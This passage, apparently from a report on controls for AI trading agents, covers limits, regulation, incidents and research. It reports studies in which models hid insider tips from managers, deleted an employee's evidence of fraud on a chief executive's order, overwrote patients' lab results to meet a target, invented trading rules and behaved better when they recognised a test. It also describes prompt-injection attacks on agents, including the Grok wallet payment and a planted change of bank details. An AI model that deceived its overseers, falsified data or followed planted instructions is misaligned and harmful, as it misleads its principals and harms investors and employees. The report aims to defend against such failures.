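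Using copies of one model also weakens the separation of duties. If one copy proposes a trade and another checks it, a document that misleads the first will probably mislead the second. A firm that wants an independent check should use conventional software, a person or at least a different model. The check should also take its evidence from an outside source, as Société Générale finally did.

*Leave.* A principal can easily suspend an agent for two weeks, but has to choose the replacement carefully. A copy with the same stored notes would probably repeat the same mistakes. A different system, given only the exchange's records and the mandate, would have to work out what each position was for, so it would be more likely to find a position that nobody could explain.

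### How language models behave under pressure

In the best-known test, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a simulated firm under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about a merger that wasn't yet public, traded on it, and left the tip out when it reported the trade to its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. The experiment showed that a model could do this, but GPT-4 is now far out of date.

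Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the test on seven downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. They varied the instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and the kind of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of runs, they also hid their reason for the trade, both in their report and when the manager asked directly.

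Teams of three agents did worse than single agents, trading on the tip in 68.2% of runs and persisting with the deception in 62.2%. The difference is mainly that teams traded on the tip more often. After trading, single agents kept up the deception 88% of the time and teams 91%. One team member gathered information, one recommended a trade and one decided, so none had the job of checking the others. The result shows that dividing the work among several agents doesn't by itself create a check, but it isn't evidence against separation of duties.

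Further training cut persistent deception by teams from 80% to 3% in the condition where the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions were ethical. The training examples contained no insider trading, so the models hadn't just memorised the right answer to this test.

Shkolnikov reran the scenario on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured, before each model answered, how strongly it favoured denying the tip. Both favoured denial more when the manager didn't already know about the tip. The difference was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

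He also criticises the original experiment for supplying the role and the objective, which means it can't show that the model developed a deceptive goal of its own. That criticism is sound, but it matters less to a principal, who supplies a role and an objective to every trading agent. In one of his more tentative results, an instruction to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would have cost the account its gains. This matters more to principals because, if it holds up, they can't steer a model with rewards the way firms try to steer traders with bonuses.

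Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, and later updated it with some of the leading models of 2026. Each agent had a performance target it could reach only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a medical trial but found only 30 who qualified, so it overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others.

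| Model | Share of runs with a deliberate violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% |

Gemini broke the rules about as often when the prompt merely stated a desirable target (45.0% of runs) as when it required the result (42.5%). Only four of the 40 scenarios concern finance, and other AI models judged the outcomes, so the figures can't be used to predict how often a trading agent would break the rules. But they show that a firm's choice of model can matter as much as its choice of employee.

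An agent in a control role may also face pressure from a superior who wants its help. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested this in January 2026 with a fictional crypto trading firm. The agent monitored staff messages under instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud, the chief executive attacked him, and the agent was then asked to delete the employee's messages. Nine of the 16 models deleted them in at least nine of ten runs. GPT-5.2, o3 and two Claude models never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. The instructions pushed the models strongly towards obedience, but a dishonest manager could write similar ones. Some models would then be as ineffective a check as Kerviel's assistant was.

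People are also an imperfect standard. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared the advice that 1,201 people and seven language models gave to simulated investors. The people endorsed fraudulent investments 13–14% of the time, compared with 0% for the models. When an investor was already enthusiastic, the people also withheld warnings two to four times as often as the models. However, the human participants were members of the public, not professional advisers, and giving advice is easier than resisting a temptation to trade. None of the insider-trading tests includes a human comparison, so they can't show whether a model is more or less honest than a trader in the same position.

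### Thousands of tests before the first trade

A bank can interview a trader and check references, but it can't put the same person in the same tempting situation 10,000 times, as it can with software. A record of 300 trades without a breach suggests a breach rate below about 1%, while 10,000 independent tests without a breach suggest a rate below about 0.03%.

Even that may not be enough for an agent that trades often. An agent that makes 200 decisions on each of 250 trading days makes 50,000 a year, so a 0.03% violation rate would mean 15 violations. The tests also have to differ from one another, because repeating the same scenarios many times reveals little about how an agent would behave in a new one. Claude Opus 4.7 had 80 clean runs in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, but these were two versions each of 40 scenarios. If only the scenarios are counted as independent, its true failure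 rate could still be as high as 8.8%.

As Rivasseau notes, models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and they may behave better as a result. Job applicants do the same in interviews. A principal can reduce the problem by building tests from real trading days, with the same tools, data and message formats that the agent will encounter in deployment.

### Should a model update count as a new hire?

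When a firm replaces a trader, the newcomer doesn't automatically inherit the old trader's limits. One reason to treat a model update the same way is that it can make conduct better or worse. When Li and colleagues compared nine current models with their predecessors, the violation rate had risen in four families and fallen in five, so a principal who assumed the newer version was safer would have been wrong nearly half the time.

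Switching to another company's model can change how an agent trades. In Alpha Arena, a public contest in which models trade under identical instructions, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen used a lot of leverage, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). In a six-week live test by the University of Hong Kong, Qwen gained nearly 10% while DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Six weeks is much too short to tell which model is better, but the gap shows that they made different trades.

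But if every update means months of probation, firms will keep using old models with known faults, even when an update would fix them. Unlike with a new hire, the principal can give the updated model the cases the old model decided and compare the answers. If the two models disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases, people can review those 300 within a few days.

A reasonable rule is that an update ends a model's authority, as a departure ends a trader's, but that testing can restore it faster for the new version. It isn't enough for the two versions to agree on past cases, since they may share a fault or differ only in conditions missing from the archive. It therefore makes sense to start the new version with less money. A later section covers how to increase its authority in stages.

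The same rule should apply to changes in the agent's tools, data sources and prompt, since even rewording one question greatly changed Shkolnikov's results. A principal needs a record of all these changes and a right, in its contract with the vendor, to keep the same model version. Otherwise the vendor can replace the model overnight, and the principal may find out only from the trades.

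## Limits that bind whatever the agent decides

Even thousands of clean tests leave some chance that an agent will break its mandate, so the principal also needs hard limits, which the agent can't override. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, published a briefing on algorithmic trading that defines such limits strictly (ESMA, 2026). Under the full text, a block isn't hard if a trader or trading desk can override it (RegAlert, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Traders also shouldn't be able to get round a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones.

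The same test applies to an agent. If the agent's login lets it edit a limit or switch off the program that checks that limit, the limit is only a soft control. ESMA expects trading, risk management and compliance staff to set hard blocks together, and risk and compliance staff to take part in any later change.

### Permitted assets and counterparties

A list of permitted assets limits what the agent can hold, and a list of permitted counterparties limits who can hold the principal's money or owe the principal money. The principal sets both lists in the mandate, and compliance staff can remove assets that the firm may not legally trade.

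These lists often fail because they are too coarse. An entry such as "US-listed shares and funds" would include a fund designed to move three times as much as its index each day, so $1m in that fund carries the risk of $3m in the index. On a blockchain, anyone can create a token with the same name as a well-known one, so the list has to identify each token by its unique address. A counterparty can also become unsafe after the principal approves it, and the list gives no protection until someone removes that counterparty.

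### Order size, price and rate

A size limit caps the damage from one order, but it doesn't limit the total position if the software never adds the orders up, as in the earlier example of the $12m position. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order as well as the smaller orders it is split into, and to keep a running total in case the program that sends the smaller orders gets stuck in a loop.

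A price band rejects orders too far from a reference price. Risk managers need to set it separately for each asset, since a 5% move is rare for a government bond and routine for many cryptocurrencies. The band can block a sale that the principal needs. If the reference price is $50 and the band is 5%, the lowest permitted price is $47.50. If bad news then sends the market to $46, a stop-loss can't sell until someone widens the band or the reference price falls far enough.

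Trading venues enforce some of these limits themselves. Equiduct's *Risk Management Layer* (2025) describes the controls at a European share-trading venue, which include caps on order value and total value traded, price collars and restrictions on particular shares. These controls would still apply if a trading firm's own checks crashed. However, a venue sees only the orders sent to it, and ESMA tells firms not to rely on venue limits alone.

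A rate limit caps how many messages an agent can send in a given time. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU regulation known as RTS 6, also requires a throttle on repeated trades. After a set number of executions, the trading system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Cancellations count toward the rate limit, so an agent that has reached it might be unable to withdraw its own orders, and the firm needs a separate route for cancelling them.

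Together, the size and rate limits determine how fast an agent can build a position. An agent allowed to send 100 orders a minute, each worth up to $500,000, can buy $50m a minute without breaking either limit.

### Position caps and the arithmetic of a runaway agent

Suppose a fault makes that agent buy continuously. The loss is roughly:

loss ≈ min(build-up rate × detection time, exposure cap) × adverse move

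"Min" means the smaller of the two amounts. Detection time runs until someone stops the orders, and the adverse move is the percentage by which the price falls before the firm can sell. If staff take 20 minutes to stop the orders, the agent buys $1bn of stock, and a 2% fall costs the firm $20m. With a $100m cap, the buying stops after two minutes and the same fall costs $2m.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $100m cap |
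|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1m | $1m |
| 5 minutes | $5m | $2m |
| 20 minutes | $20m | $2m |
| 45 minutes | $45m | $2m |

After the first two minutes, the capped loss does not depend on how quickly anyone notices. RTS 6 requires firms' monitoring systems to generate alerts within five seconds of an event. This agent could buy about $4m of stock in that time, and it would keep buying until a person responded to the alert.

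The table probably understates the losses without a cap, because a very large position moves the price against its owner. This probably happened to Knight Capital, which built up positions at about $150m a minute.

The formula also leaves out trading costs. If the agent buys $50m of stock each minute and immediately sells it, it never holds more than $50m, so the $100m cap has no effect. If each round trip loses 0.2% to the spread and price impact, the agent loses $100,000 a minute, or $39m over a 6.5-hour trading day. A limit on total value traded or on daily losses would stop this.

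The principal or its risk managers should set the position cap, and the agent should have no way to raise it. A common mistake is to count only completed purchases. An agent with $90m of stock and $40m of pending purchases will end up with $130m, so RTS 6 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. A separate cap on each account can also fail, since an agent with three accounts could reach three times the intended total.

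A leverage cap limits the position relative to the principal's own capital. Losses reduce that capital, so they can push an account over the cap even if the agent does nothing, as with Long-Term Capital Management. A check on new orders won't correct this, because the account has to sell assets after their price has fallen to get back under the cap.

### Loss limits and price gaps

Stop-losses, daily loss limits and drawdown limits act only after the account has lost money, and none guarantees the agent's sale price. If the price gaps down 9% overnight, a $10m position with a 2% stop loses $900,000 instead of the intended maximum of about $200,000. To cap that loss at $200,000, the principal would have to limit the position to about $2.2m beforehand.

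A daily loss limit resets every morning, so an agent that loses 2% a day for ten days loses about 18% without breaking a 2% limit. A 10% drawdown limit would stop it on the sixth day. Both limits depend on an accurate valuation, so neither will trigger on time if the account holds a rarely traded asset and the software still uses last week's price.

The mandate must also specify what happens when a loss limit triggers. If the software blocks every order, the agent can't sell the losing position. If it sells everything at once, it may get the worst price of the day. It can instead block only orders that would increase risk, but the existing position can then keep losing money. The principal can raise a loss limit, but preferably not on the day it triggers, when the temptation to win the money back is strongest.

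### Withdrawal rights and the kill switch

A trading agent needs permission to buy and sell, but it rarely needs permission to send money out of the account. Withholding withdrawal permission limits losses from theft and mistaken payments, which usually cannot be reversed on a blockchain. Only the principal should be able to grant this permission.

A ban on withdrawals does not stop money from leaving the account through a bad trade. An attacker who manipulates the agent's inputs might get it to pay $1m for a worthless token that the attacker is selling. The account would record this as a purchase, so the ban would not apply. A list of permitted assets or a price band could block the trade.

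A kill switch cancels open orders and stops new ones. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue they use. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any group of them, though this doesn't have to be done with a single button. It makes sense to let many people use the switch but only a few restart trading, because a needless stop usually costs less than a mistaken restart.

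The kill switch doesn't close positions. If the runaway agent holds $100m of stock when someone stops it, the stock can still fall. Stopping an agent can even add risk. If an agent buys $100m of one bond and someone stops it before it can sell short a similar one as a hedge, the fund is left with $100m of unhedged bonds. The switch may also fail along with the agent if both run on the same computers.

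### What US and EU rules require

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule that the SEC later enforced against Knight. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, including when a customer uses the broker's connection. RTS 6 applies to EU investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept its own copy after leaving the EU. The table compares the text of the US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) with the main trading controls in RTS 6.

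| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual orders | Reject orders beyond set prices or sizes, and likely duplicates | Set price collars and maximum values, volumes and message counts |
| Total exposure | Set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Set market and credit risk limits, and position limits for derivatives |
| Restricted assets | Block orders from anyone not allowed to trade them | Block orders from traders without permission |
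| Emergency stop | Not mentioned | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once |
| Control of the limits | The broker's "direct and exclusive control" for financial limits | Exceptions only for a specific trade, after checks by risk managers and approval by a designated person |
| Review | Yearly, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly self-assessment |

RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) also requires a firm to set limits before it starts using an algorithm. These must cover the number of assets and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. The firm must record who made and who approved any material change to the trading software.

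Neither rule specifies how large a firm's limits should be. The US rule also mainly addresses the broker's exposure, not the customer's. A customer's agent could lose most of a $100,000 account without endangering the broker, so the customer needs tighter limits than the broker does.

The US rule, Rule 15c3-5, may soon change slightly. In June 2026, the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposed repealing Rule 611, which restricts trading at a worse price than another venue displays. The proposal lists Rule 15c3-5 among the rules needing matching changes, and it invited comments until 17 August. Rule 15c3-5 refers to Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders for exchanges, so the change would probably not affect the trading limits.

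In its briefing, ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI and other advanced methods when they set their limits. The briefing isn't binding and doesn't amend RTS 6. It followed a 2024 review of such limits across the EU, which found that most firms had them but that their practices were not always robust. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reached a similar conclusion. Most of the firms it reviewed understood RTS 6 well, but their compliance varied significantly, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

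### Citigroup: 711 warnings and a missing limit

On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58m of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444bn of shares in 349 companies, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all of them except the hard blocks. A second pop-up then gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196bn, and the trader clicked OK. Poor screen design helps explain the first mistake, but the second shows that people can also dismiss a short warning that states the correct figure.

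| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58m |
| Sale the trader entered | $444bn |
| Stopped by two hard blocks in the order system | $248bn |
| Stopped by checks in the trading system | $7bn |
| Sent to an algorithm to sell over the day | $189bn |
| Suspended while the algorithm was running | $163bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4bn |

The algorithm sold about $100m of shares a minute for 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48m, or 3.4% of the amount sold.

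Hard blocks prevented a far larger loss, but Citigroup had set one of them, a $2bn limit on each order, much too high. The average order in the mistaken sale was about $1.3bn. In the intended sale it would have been about $166,000, so the limit was roughly 12,000 times that size. The London desk had no hard limit on the sale as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. Even a limit of $1bn, 17 times the intended sale, would have blocked the entire sale.

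When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspends orders during execution. It failed to review whether the new level was still effective. A principal can avoid this mistake by setting an expiry date whenever it temporarily loosens a control.

Staff monitoring didn't make up for the weak limits. The desk on duty received 284 alerts about the orders and didn't escalate them. A second team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale.

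The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8m, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it another £33.9m in its *Final Notice* (2024), bringing the total to about £61.6m.

An agent could also put a dollar amount in the field for units. Unlike the trader, it could read all 711 warnings in seconds, but might still ignore them. A hard limit on the whole sale would have rejected the order whatever the agent decided.

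### DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents with real money

In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe DX Terminal Pro, a system built by their own firm that combined hard limits with guidance in prompts. Over 21 days, 3,505 agents, all using the same Qwen model, traded real ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for 12 tokens created for the event. Users provided more than 5,000 ETH, and the agents traded about $20m. Users could give instructions, withdraw uninvested ETH or pause an agent, but they couldn't choose ordinary trades.

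Software outside the model restricted which tokens the agents could trade, kept trades within the available balance, and capped trade size and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained). The agents had permission to swap tokens but not to withdraw money or change settings. Users could also set five sliders for preferences such as trading activity and trade size, and describe a strategy in their own words. These instructions went into the prompt, so they were soft controls that the model might not follow.

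The soft controls worked fairly well on average. Agents on the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ETH on a trade, compared with about 95% on the highest. Agents on the most active setting made six times as many trades as those on the least active one. But in tests before the launch, small changes in wording had large effects. When the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, numerical guidance meant to set the pace of trading caused agents on the most active setting to trade less than those on the middle one.

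The agents also invented rules. In the tests, 57% of sell decisions cited one, such as "Rule A". The developers reduced this to 3% by editing the prompt to remove wording that sounded like law, explain that past decisions were not precedents and tell the agents not to make up rules. Both percentages are approximate because another AI model classified the explanations. A hard limit wouldn't normally catch this mistake, because it would allow the sale of a permitted token in a permitted amount even if the agent made up the reason.

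Barton and colleagues also report that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully. This figure covers only transactions that passed the checks and went to the blockchain, so it excludes malformed responses and rejected trades. For example, if the checks rejected 100 of 1,000 proposed trades and 899 of the other 900 settled, the reported rate would be 99.9%, although only 89.9% of the proposed trades settled. The figure doesn't show how often the model tried to break a limit, whether the trades made money, or whether they followed the users' instructions.

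Users could set some of the hard limits very loosely. Maximum slippage could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and at 50% an agent could lose half of a trade's value on a bad price. The cap on trade size ranged from 5% to 100% of available ETH. Even a 5% cap would only slow an agent's buying, without limiting its total position. An agent that bought at every opportunity would spend 90% of its ETH in 45 purchases, which would take three to four hours because the system called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour.

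Barton and colleagues don't list a hard limit on turnover or total losses. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that swapped its whole balance back and forth 15 times would lose about half of it, even if prices never moved. The prompt included an instruction to wait before trading the same token again, but that was also a soft control.

The study shows that a system can apply hard limits to thousands of agents with real money. It doesn't show how much money the limits saved, because no group of agents traded without them. The results also come from one model in one small market, and the developers have an interest in showing that their system was reliable. Most users didn't make money, even though settlement was reliable. Among the 87 owners who actively used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat, 41% finished with a profit, the highest share in any active group.

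### What tight limits cost

A tight limit can block a good trade, but blocked trades cost money on average only if the agent can forecast well enough to profit. The evidence that Zhu and Cai reviewed gives no reason to assume it can. If it can't, blocking its trades saves some fees. It is therefore reasonable to start with tight limits and expect the agent's supporters to justify loosening them.

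Blocking a hedge is more harmful. Suppose an agent under a $100m cap on total purchases and short sales buys $60m of one bond, then tries to sell short $60m of a similar one. The cap allows only $40m of the second trade, leaving the fund with $20m of unhedged bonds. The software can avoid this by checking both trades together before permitting either. RTS 6 allows a firm to send other blocked orders under a temporary exception in exceptional circumstances, but a designated person must approve it, and the opportunity may have passed by then.

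Tight loss limits can force an agent to sell just before the price recovers. Suppose a 2% stop-loss on a $10m position triggers ten times in a year and loses $200,000 each time, or $2m in total. If the agent had held on, the price might have returned to its starting point eight times and fallen 10% twice, which would also have lost $2m. In this example, the stop saves money only if more than one in five of the falls continue to 10%. The stop still makes the largest single loss much smaller, unless the price jumps past it. But if many agents have stops at similar prices, their sales can push the price down further.

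Limits can also give a false sense of security. Citigroup's $2bn limit was a hard block, yet it let through orders thousands of times larger than the trader intended. Agents may treat a maximum as a target. In tests of DX Terminal Pro, some agents took "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal shares of each token and kept trading to maintain them. An agent that doesn't know its limits will waste time on orders that the software rejects, so the principal should probably disclose the limits but test whether the agent then trades closer to them.

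ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit triggers. A limit that triggers every day is probably blocking ordinary trades, and staff may get used to approving exceptions without much thought. If a limit hasn't triggered in two years, the agent may have behaved well or the limit may be too loose, so the principal should compare the limit with the largest order or position the agent has needed in that time.

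## Instructions the agent may act on, and information it may only read

A cap on order size can't show who decided to trade. If an agent sends a stranger $300 because of a message the stranger wrote, the payment may pass every hard limit even though the principal never wanted it. Agents built on language models are especially prone to this mistake because they receive both instructions and information as text.

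A conventional algorithm reads each price from a field reserved for prices, so a price can't turn into an order. A language model receives its mandate, the account balance, the news and any emails as one long text, and it may follow a sentence from an email as if the principal had written it. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that current defences try to separate instructions from data "on a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

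Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form meant for a name or address. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but the NCSC says in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that prompt injection may never have such a complete fix. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 benchmark in which planted instructions worked in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases, depending on which of three leading models ran the agent. The benchmark didn't test trading agents.

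### False inputs and unauthorised instructions

A false input misinforms the agent and distorts its forecast. An unauthorised instruction gets the agent to act outside its mandate, even if all the information it has read is correct. An investigator can tell them apart by assuming the text was true and asking whether the mandate would then have allowed the action.

Suppose an agent sells a company's shares after reading a fake headline that regulators are investigating the company. The headline is a false input, because the sale would have been an ordinary trading decision if the report had been true. The loss is a prediction loss unless the mandate required the agent to check the source. Wang and Saxena gave three 2026 models a holding of 300 shares and one unsourced headline of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. Each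 sale covered all or nearly all of the holding.

The models also read real hoaxes, including a 2013 tweet that mentioned Barack Obama, sent from the Associated Press's hacked account. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers identified the hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead of Obama's name, Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. It had probably recognised a famous hoax without judging whether the report was credible, and that recognition wouldn't help against a new hoax.

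One defence is to require a second source before the agent acts. In the simulated market of 400 agents described earlier, this removed the effect of the fake headline. But when the check failed for half of the agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

In May 2026, an outsider got Grok, a chatbot on X, to post a public reply that contained an unauthorised payment command. Bankrbot, a program that carries out crypto transactions, treated the reply as a valid order and sent tokens from a wallet linked to Grok (CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*). The tokens were worth roughly $150,000, and about 80% of the money later came back (BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*). The control failed because a public post counted as permission to spend. The transfer involved no forecast, and Grok's reply didn't need to contain a false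 statement.

*Trident* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, describes an attack that uses a line of text as both a false input and an unauthorised instruction. A user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice, but an attacker has added a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. The line is a false input because the user would want the agent to pay the new account if the change were real. It is also an unauthorised instruction because the user never allowed the agent to rely on an email to determine which account belongs to the caterer. A trading firm faces the same problem when it receives a message that a broker's settlement account has changed.

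The principal can settle such cases in advance by stating in the mandate which source the agent must use for each kind of fact. For example, prices might come only from the exchange, and account numbers only from a register that a person has verified. Under that mandate, an agent that takes an account number from an email is in breach even if the number is correct. If it pays $5,000 to a fraudster as a result, the whole amount is a control loss, because a working check against the register would have blocked the payment.

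An investigator can't always tell from an order whether the agent was following an instruction or acting on information. If an agent sells after reading a research note that ends with "sell everything now", it may have found the evidence convincing or obeyed the last sentence. The investigator can rerun the decision several times without that sentence. If the agent then usually holds, it probably treated that sentence as an instruction, although it might also have taken it as a sign of the analyst's confidence.

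### Lobstar Wilde: a $300 gift that became 52 million tokens

In February 2026, an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in crypto tokens and instead sent its entire holding, nominally worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its developer, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and permission to trade. Accounts of the agent's instructions differ, but neither version limited what it could give away. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that its objective was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, while Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun.

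Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who asked for money on X. On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment.

Earlier that day, Pash had found that the agent's session had crashed because a software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. He started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent recovered its habit of giving from them, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked the balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

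Other reports describe a decimal error. ChainCatcher says the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283, and Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives nearly the same figures. Pash's explanation is more convincing. In a post quoted by ForkLog, the agent also said it sent its entire holdings. It would be a strange coincidence if those holdings were almost exactly a thousand times the intended gift, so someone probably derived the 52,439 from the amount sent.

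Estimates of the tokens' value range from Finance Magnates' $250,000 to Pash's $450,000, but the recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because there were few buyers. An adequate control would still have allowed the $300 gift. Since the agent made no price forecast, nearly all the rest is a control loss, whichever valuation one uses. The publicity later brought in enough trading fees to raise the wallet's value above $300,000.

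Pash says that nobody hacked or tricked the agent. The stranger's request wasn't an unauthorised instruction either, since the agent had permission to give money away. But the agent confused information with authority. Its balance showed how much the wallet held, not how much the agent was allowed to give to one person.

A hard limit of $500 on each gift would have blocked the transfer at any of these valuations. It would also have worked after the crash, because it wouldn't depend on the agent's memory. Pash recommends checking the balance before and after a transaction, but this is only a soft control if the agent does the checking.

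The strangers' tokens had also increased the capital the agent controlled, on paper, from roughly $50,000 to $500,000 without any decision by Pash. A principal can prevent this by capping the total an agent may control and having separate software move any excess out of its reach.

### SAGE-Fin: permission for one exact action

Tang and colleagues built SAGE-Fin, software that requires a separate authorisation for each action. If an agent wants to buy $4,000 of Apple shares because their price has been rising, that purchase needs its own authorisation.

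1. Conventional code turns the agent's proposal into a form that states the type of action, the asset, the amount and the account. If the code can't do this, it rejects the proposal.
2. The software looks up the evidence that this type of action requires. A live trade needs a current price, an estimate of trading costs, test results for the strategy and the user's authorisation, among other things. Anything missing or out of date goes on a list, so the agent can't hide the gap behind confident prose.
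3. The software calculates how much authority the agent has under current conditions. This may be enough for a live trade, only for a simulated one, or for neither.
4. If the agent has enough authority, the software issues a receipt for this exact order. The receipt names the account and the conditions that must still hold, and it expires after a set time.
5. Just before the order goes out, the software checks everything again. If the price is now out of date or the account has fallen too far, the receipt is no longer valid, and the agent needs a new one.
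6. After the trade, the software compares the result with the receipt. If the agent bought too much, for example, its authority shrinks until someone resolves the incident.

In simplified form, the calculation in step 3 is:

permitted size = normal size × account factor × reservation factor × evidence factor × market factor

Each factor is between 0 and 1, so a favorable condition can't offset an unfavorable one. Suppose the normal size is $10,000, recent losses set the account factor at 0.5, and money reserved for other orders sets the reservation factor at 0.8. If the other two factors are 1, the result is $10,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $4,000. The software then rounds down to a size on a preset list. If the list contains $1,000, $2,500 and $5,000, the agent can buy only $2,500 of Apple shares.

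The market factor depends on a model's estimate of market conditions, and it falls to zero if the estimate indicates severe stress. A limit based on an estimate can fail, as JPMorgan's did. But if the model here wrongly estimates that conditions are calm, the other factors still apply, because the market factor can't exceed 1.

A receipt for 40,000 tokens wouldn't have covered Lobstar Wilde's transfer of 52 million. But if the agent had asked for a receipt only after misreading its balance, it would have requested one for 52 million, and the software would have needed a cap on the amount to stop the transfer.

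SAGE-Fin also prevents risk rules proposed in conversation from taking effect immediately. Tang and colleagues give the example "block strategies when drawdown exceeds five percent", which doesn't specify the period for measuring drawdown or what to do if the account data are out of date. Before the rule can take effect, someone has to settle such details, test the resulting code on past events, run it alongside the live system without letting it block anything, and get the owner's approval.

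There is very little evidence of how well SAGE-Fin works. Its 616 test cases used ready-made forms and no language model. Of the 587 cases that the full rules reject, a simpler check on wording and evidence approved 296, and a version without the final recheck approved 61. The full version approved none, but only because its own rules define which cases count as rejections.

A crypto platform has used the part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers. The platform's internal review was strongly positive, but Tang and colleagues could not disclose any figures. The part that controls trades is still a prototype. It keeps no record of used receipts, so an agent could reuse a receipt for an identical order.

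### What academic trading agents leave to the model

Published trading agents mostly rely on the language model to do such checks. Wang and Saxena screened the titles and abstracts of 127 candidate papers from 2023 to 2026 and read 40 of the papers in full. Fifteen described a distinct trading agent in enough detail to assess. Two evaluators separately rated each design on nine measures, four for market shocks and five for security, by checking whether the paper mentioned each feature on a list.

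No design earned full credit on any market-shock measure. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. No design both records where a news item came from and requires a second source before trading.

Seven of the designs have published code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. Two of the programs run model-written code on the operator's own computer without isolating it, so a malicious news item could cause worse harm than a bad trade. Four save notes for later decisions without checking their content. Based on its paper, QuantAgent had the best ratings for market shocks, but its published code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that the paper describes.

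These seven programs are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, so they have less need for hard limits. The danger arises when someone connects one to a real account without adding such limits.

| Comparison of ratings | Identical ratings |
|---|---|
| Two human evaluators, 15 designs | 126 of 135 (93%) |
| Human evaluators and a language model, 5 designs | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Papers and published code, 7 designs | 39 of 63 (62%) |
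| Three AI audits of the same code, 7 designs | 56 of 63 (89%) |

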